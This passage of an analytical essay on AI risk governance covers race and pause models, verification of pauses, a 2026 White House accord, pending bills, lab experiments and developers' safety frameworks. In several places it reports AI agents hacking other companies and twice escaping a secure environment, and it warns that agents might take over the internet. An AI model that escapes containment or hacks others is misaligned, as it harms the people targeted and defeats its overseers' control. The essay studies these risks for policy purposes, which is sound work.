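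This requires the parties to want different things from the risk, as they might if one preferred military systems and the other medical research. American politicians seem to disagree more about how much risk to accept than about what they want from it, both within and between the parties. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), neither party had united behind a plan by mid-September. President Trump had called the danger a "hoax", but his fellow Republican, Senator Thom Tillis, rejected that description. Another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, had backed a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to make the Energy Department test advanced AI. Some Democrats opposed a fellow Democrat's bill because it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

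Voters seem less divided than their representatives. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. If the respondents were split evenly between two parties, at least 82% of each party's supporters must have agreed. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary audit to a ban, so respondents may still disagree about how strict the rules should be.

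Disagreement about how much risk to accept has different effects from disagreement about how to use it. It gives a government a reason to limit what its successor can change. A permissive government that expects a stricter successor might let companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, which is irreversible, while a strict government that expects a permissive successor might pass laws or sign treaties that are hard to undo. The strict government is unlikely to use up the risk allowance to restrain its successor, as Persson and Svensson's stubborn conservative did by running up debt, because that would create the danger it wanted to prevent.

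Turnover is therefore a weak reason to expect lasting overspending in the United States, and a weaker one in China, where the ruling party doesn't face competitive elections.

### Races between states

Rival governments share the danger of a catastrophe, but they also compete for power. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combines the older ideas of the security dilemma and the patent race. In the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, each state's efforts to protect itself threaten the other, and each weighs extra power against a higher risk of catastrophe. In a patent race, nobody knows who will finish first, and the winner gains an advantage. A state in a race that combines these features may accept a danger to both sides to avoid coming second.

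In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states that choose how safe to be under different assumptions about what they know of each other's capabilities. They mainly ask how risk depends on uncertainty about those capabilities and on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage determines who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example shows why decisiveness matters. If cutting safety had half as much effect on a team's chance of winning, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

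In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks whether two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The model deducts 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The table shows a country's expected payoff from each choice.

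| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Without an agreement both advance, and each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Both countries advance because they are competing for strategic control. If each kept half of that control whatever it did, and the danger stayed the same, pausing would be worth 2.5 if the rival paused and 2.2 if it advanced. Advancing would be worth only 1.6 and 1.0, so both countries would pause. If the danger disappeared and the contest for control remained, both would still advance. The countries in Krogstrup and Wyplosz's model also harm each other, but they borrow too much because they share the cost of borrowing, without competing for any prize.

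This result depends partly on Gan's decision to leave the economic growth that AI could bring out of the payoffs. If the payoffs included growth, a country might advance to get it even without a rival, and leave foreigners to bear part of the danger. The fact that countries share the danger would then matter too.

A national risk allowance can also backfire if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance worldwide. The ceiling slows the leader mostly in the late stage, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

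### How long a verified pause could last

In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% if both countries race to 27% if both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research. But this assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI defensively. If each country carries on until it reaches that stage itself, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

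The country that is behind may be tempted to restart in secret. In the scenario it is six months behind, and at first it makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months. Inspectors have to discover a secret restart within that time so that the leader can resume before it loses its lead.

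They don't have to catch every cheat. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if inspectors do, while a country that keeps the agreement gets 2.5. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make the two choices equal:

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

If inspectors have 12 months to discover a restart, inspections this thorough reduce each country's payoff by about 0.86. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, both countries should be willing to accept them.

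But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret restart would succeed sooner. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up after a year of pausing, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would have to work faster, which costs more. From month 18.9 of the pause, they would have less than 6.9 months, and inspections would cost more than cooperation is worth.

Halving the cost of inspections would extend the limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower also committed to matching the leader's safety research, the limit would be month 25.5. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years (60 months).

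This kind of agreement is harder to keep when the countries are similar. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Krogstrup and Wyplosz's common ceiling on deficits, by contrast, worked largely because the two countries were identical. Public debt is also much easier to check, and a government whose neighbour borrows too much loses money rather than its strategic position.

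Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the scenario, a follower that restarts in secret can overtake a leader that waits out a 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the final stage first. With a 32% chance of discovery, a secret restart still has a 68% chance of success, which a government might find unacceptable even if it expected its rival to comply. Both countries may also race anyway, since racing remains a stable outcome even with inspections.

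It is also unknown how difficult inspections would be in practice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) leaves open how easily countries could verify restrictions on AI research, and identifies secret data centres as the hardest problem. This problem grows as AI becomes better at research, because a hidden project then needs only computing power, not human experts.

### A voluntary accord and the bills that followed

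Governments can also try to restrain their own companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

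1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the whole process.

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so by Gan's estimates it would not slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

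The accord is a weaker commitment than a typical fiscal rule. Unlike a deficit limit, it gives outsiders no number to compare with the published accounts, and a later president could drop it without repealing anything.

Congress had been discussing stronger measures. Earlier in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the day of the accord, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Soon afterwards, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

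The November elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three stronger proposals that had been made by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by then.

- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.
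- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would also use independent testers, but would not set binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to address the speed of development directly. It would let a federal agency require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. Emergency powers to halt development would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the entire dangerous period in Gan's scenario.

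A present-biased government would like this delay because it could take credit for restraint now and leave the burden for later. But a new regulator also needs time to hire staff and write standards, so the delay doesn't prove bias. A law with a delayed start is still a stronger commitment than a plan to act next year, because a later Congress would have to repeal the law to undo it.

The administration has tightened its policy without a new law. A White House task force told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The next administration could reverse the current policy as easily as this one introduced it.

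### Bias or a different judgement of the danger

The government's own reasons for resisting mandatory limits are competition with China, economic growth and doubt that the danger is real. In September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that warnings about human extinction were overstated and that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Basu reports that Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

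These reasons don't necessarily show bias. Suppose a government thinks Chinese leadership in AI would be a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, and that slowing down would make Chinese leadership 20 percentage points more likely. Slowing down then does as much harm as adding 4 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The government should slow down if it thinks this would prevent 10 points of catastrophe risk, but not if it thinks this would prevent only 1. Two governments that care equally about their citizens could therefore disagree just because they have different estimates of how much risk a slowdown would prevent.

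But a government may also be wrong about what makes it safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges the belief that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. That belief draws on the old idea that military superiority deters enemies, but superior weapons protect a country only if it can control them. A government that overlooked this would take too much risk by mistake, much as voters under fiscal illusion support too much borrowing, and longer terms of office would not correct the mistake.

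Johnson's argument about China also cannot explain by itself why companies should decide whether to slow down. In the same remarks, according to Roll Call, Johnson said companies should slow down if they want to. But a voluntary slowdown by American companies would help China as much as a compulsory one of the same length. A government worried only about China should also welcome an agreement that restrained both countries, if inspectors could verify it.

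A government can count growth as a real benefit to citizens without being biased, but it would be biased if it gave extra weight to growth before the next election and too little to the danger afterwards. Officials' statements can't reveal this bias while the officials deny that the danger is large. Better evidence would be a government that accepted a high estimate of the risk and still refused to slow down, even when its rivals had agreed to slow down too.

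## What experiments and developers' commitments show

What people do when restraint costs them something is better evidence of their motives than what they say about the danger. The explanations of overspending predict different behaviour:

- **Common pool:** total risk rises when more developers share the danger.
- **Contest:** a developer takes more risk when it is behind and could still catch up.
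- **Present bias:** a developer plans to be careful later, then drops the plan when the time comes.
- **Shared danger as a restraint:** developers take less risk when a catastrophe would cost them more.

These predictions overlap. In Gan's model, for example, extra rivals can also intensify the contest. Nobody can experiment with real catastrophes, so the evidence comes from games played for small sums of money and from rules AI companies have written for themselves.

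### Two companies in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to play technology companies online, each against one rival. In every round, both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step. Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned it 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending at each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, which the two split if they were level.

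Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback that would wipe out the participant's own earnings. Choosing Unsafe in every round carried the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game, and choosing it half the time carried half that risk. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback.

In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two participants who always choose Safe split the prize and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that participant wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine carries a risk of only 10%, so that participant's expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99. But if both choose Unsafe in every round at that maximum risk, each can expect only about 7. When the maximum risk is 10%, two participants who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each, slightly more than they would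 earn by always choosing Safe.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The data supported neither of their main preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and people who accepted more risk in a separate gamble were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a 10% version, in which participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often than in the other two. (One caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the test results and regressions support the direction given here.) Participants were therefore only a little more careful when the danger to themselves was much greater.

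The paper's other findings are exploratory, from a search for patterns after the researchers' predictions had failed. The clearest pattern is that participants responded to their rivals. If a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would now choose Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. However, some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would also make rivals' choices look alike. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

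The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the participant's first choice. After a participant had chosen Unsafe, the pattern was, if anything, the reverse. In a simpler analysis that averaged over all situations, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

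The rules of the game could also explain why participants took risks when they fell behind. A participant who is going to lose cannot suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe brings extra earnings without any danger. A struggling company with little left to lose is in a similar position. Showing that the prize causes unsafe choices would require comparing games with and without a prize, but the prize was the same in every game.

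The experiment cannot test the common-pool view, because a setback harmed only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public. It also always involved two companies, so the results cannot show whether risk-taking would increase with more developers.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if people copied those who earned more. Always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%, but at 90% the best strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. This supports the idea that a large enough danger can make restraint stable between two rivals who watch each other. But the version of the model that best fits the data assumes a lot of random behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how strongly real people respond to the danger.

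### Games with a shared threshold

Experiments on climate change fit the common-pool view better because they put every player in the same danger and offer no prize for being first. The best known is *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Students in groups of six each had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had left; otherwise, they lost it with a probability they knew in advance.

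| Chance of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the chance of loss was 10%, players were better off ignoring the target. Missing it clearly harmed a group only when the chance was 90%, and half of the groups facing that risk fell short, mostly by a small amount. A player who expected the others to pay €20 each had good reason to do the same, so these groups probably failed because players waited for one another or doubted that the others would pay.

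This result supports the view that people can use up a shared margin of safety even when there is no prize to win, and that a greater shared danger makes them more careful. But the three versions differed only in the size of the danger. Every group had six members, so this experiment also doesn't show whether adding people makes overspending worse.

Players in these groups knew exactly how much they had to collect. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't. In their basic game, ten players had to contribute 150 units together, or each would lose €15. They could first propose a target and pledge an amount, but the pledges weren't binding. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between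 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and a catastrophe became almost certain.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one more unit costs the player who contributes it €1. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, that unit saves the player €15 by preventing the catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the same unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player and €1.50 to the group. The group would gain from the contribution, but no player has a selfish reason to make it.

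Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a trust dilemma into a common-pool problem. In a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often still cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

AI development resembles the version with an uncertain threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace partly because both know where the danger begins. Real developers don't know which level of capability is dangerous, and each step may add only a little risk. Agreeing on a 1% ceiling wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because nothing happens when the total risk rises from 0.99% to 1.01%. For the ceiling to work like a known threshold, crossing it would need a guaranteed consequence, such as an automatic halt for every developer.

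### Risk measured against competitors

Some of the safety frameworks that AI companies have written for themselves use marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a competitor's model already on the market. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models:

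- **Anthropic** might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also urge the US government to act.
- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.
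- **Google DeepMind** could relax security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.
- **Meta** treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.
- **Microsoft and Amazon** compared their models with tools that were already available, which could include competitors' models.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons. Anthropic argued that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. OpenAI argued that its own safeguards could reduce the risk less if a rival's model were poorly protected. Both arguments make sense for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, blocking the same request on another may achieve little.

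How well the reasoning works depends on how attackers choose a model. Suppose five companies each have safeguards that fail against 1% of dangerous requests, and one company then weakens its safeguards until they fail against 10%. If every attacker finds the weakest model, 10% of requests succeed whatever the other four companies do. But if attackers are spread evenly across the five models and stay with the one they already use, only 2.8% succeed. If the other four companies then relax their safeguards until they fail against 9%, the overall rate rises to 9.2%, even though each of the four still has stronger safeguards than the first company.

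OpenAI's rule would forbid this if the company judged the effect correctly. But Williams and colleagues point out that the company would need to know a lot to do so. Attackers may not know about the weakest model or may find it hard to use, and they may do more harm with two models together than with either alone. A company may also underestimate a rival's safeguards because it cannot see most of them.

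The argument hardly works for loss of control, where each dangerous model can cause a catastrophe by itself. If the other developers together create a 5% chance of catastrophe and one more adds an independent 1% chance, the total rises to 5.95%. The newcomer adds 0.95 percentage points instead of 1, so its rivals' recklessness barely reduces the harm it does.

Small increases in risk also add up. If five developers each release four models a year, and each release adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, they use up an allowance of 1% in one year. Each release may look acceptable compared with the models already on the market, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Williams and colleagues warn that nobody may notice this gradual increase, especially without a regulator to watch the total. Ministries can expand a budget in the same way if each asks for only slightly more than last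 year.

Google DeepMind has removed one clause of this kind. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It deleted this sentence in September 2025 but kept the clause on relaxing security, so its policy still depends on rivals, though less explicitly. It also wrote in the new version that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

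Anthropic has since replaced its clause with a procedure, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December. The procedure applies when the company thinks that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry but wants to continue partly because its own addition to that risk is small. The company must then explain how its models compare with rivals' models, what good it does by continuing and how it has pressed for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. This makes the marginal-risk argument easier for outsiders to examine, but it still sets no limit on the total risk from all developers.

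### A promise to pause

Anthropic also used to make a stronger promise. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). It withdrew this commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Its earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.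 Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which involve highly capable models:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
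- **All its close competitors have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

A developer loses the least by waiting in these situations, because either nobody is close behind or every rival is being careful too. The policy contains no promise to wait in a close race against a careless rival, where the contest view predicts the most pressure to hurry. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and it now states that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

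The remaining commitments may soon matter. Under them, a model counts as highly capable once it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research, for example if AI helps double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. But the commitment for a company with a clear lead would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a similar model.

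Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word with the revision, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be worth anything.

In its defence, Anthropic had always intended to revise the policy as it learned more, and since October 2024 the policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But when Anthropic announced the change, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment in advance because it thought that situation was likely enough to prepare for.

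### Why the promise changed

Time inconsistency, a response to rivals and new information could each explain this change. A developer with no bias could drop a promise to pause in response to its rivals. Suppose it would lose 6 units by pausing, and the pause would bring a benefit of 9 if rivals paused too but only 3 if they did not. If it thinks its rivals have a 70% chance of pausing, it expects a benefit of 7.2, so it promises to pause. If it later learns that they won't, the expected benefit falls to 3 and it drops the promise.

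A present-biased developer might make the same promise and break it for a different reason. Suppose the cost comes now and the benefit later, and the developer applies an extra discount factor, β = 0.6, to everything after the present. Even if its rivals were certain to pause, it would now value the benefit at only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, which is less than the cost, so it would break the promise whatever they did.

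Telling these two developers apart would require seeing what they did when their rivals were ready to pause. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation. If all its close competitors adopted strong safety measures and it still refused to delay, present bias would become a much better explanation. For now, a response to rivals fits best because both of Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, although this is also the explanation the company itself gives.

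A promise can also be time-inconsistent even if whoever makes it isn't impatient. A developer may promise to pause partly to persuade other companies or the government to follow. Once they have decided whether to follow, keeping the promise can no longer influence that decision, but it would still hurt the developer. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example has the same problem. This may describe Anthropic's change well, since the company had hoped that its example would influence the industry. The public record doesn't show how much that hope mattered when the company made the promise.

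New information better explains other parts of the revision. Anthropic found that it could not specify years ahead which tests would reveal a dangerous model, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. These findings are a good reason to replace detailed requirements with a general duty to argue that a model is safe. But learning how hard it is to measure danger gives a developer no obvious reason to make its pause depend on what competitors do.

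Anthropic may instead have learned that other companies and governments would do less than it had hoped. But it already had competitors in 2023, and its first policy included an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. Anthropic had therefore already considered that possibility, although the competition may have become stronger since then.

### Calls for a common pace

Seven months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two new reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. He warned that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

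Anthropic committed to only one of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The second step would limit the pace of progress at companies in democratic countries, and the third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. Both depended on other people's agreement. In the sequel, Amodei called a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would slow development.

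Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said they agreed on the day the first essay appeared. This fits the idea that developers want a common rule but won't adopt it alone. But a common pool, a prize for leading or a lack of trust could each explain why they want one.

Self-interest is another possible explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might protect its lead. Rivals who were behind would then have reason to object, so their welcome of the proposal counts somewhat against this explanation. But they gave up nothing by agreeing while no rule existed. Barrett and Dannenberg's players also proposed ambitious targets and then failed to contribute enough. A company's support for a specific law that would slow its own work would be stronger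 evidence.

An agreement among the companies might also be illegal. On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's company SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint relies largely on the public statements of 12 September. The complaint also cites the July petition by AI company employees. These documents show that the companies wanted to slow down together, but not that anyone promised to do so or did.

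The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But they read the law as barring developers from agreeing on a common pace among themselves. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. The law may be one reason why developers that want a common rule have not written one.

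### Restraint without a common rule

Developers have still accepted some delays unilaterally. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure environment. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed releasing new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of a new model and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

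Like OpenAI's first pause, these delays suggest that information about danger can outweigh the pressure to hurry, at least for a few weeks. But a model that hacks strangers or helps criminals could also drive away its developer's customers and bring lawsuits, so the delays show less about how developers would treat dangers that fall mainly on other people.

Anthropic has also set itself a milder version of a rule it wants for everyone. It will experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The company's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. If both figures reflect what Anthropic thinks best, the gap is a rough measure of how much competition weakens restraint. But the 60 to 90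 days may be an opening bid in a negotiation, and the company calls its own wait an experiment.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic stays near the front of the race to influence its rivals, which encourages them to develop AI faster as well as more carefully. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so in this view the added care does not make up for the added speed.

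Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcements. That rise gives no sign that investors would punish a company for waiting, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is far shorter than the years of restraint in Gan's common rule.
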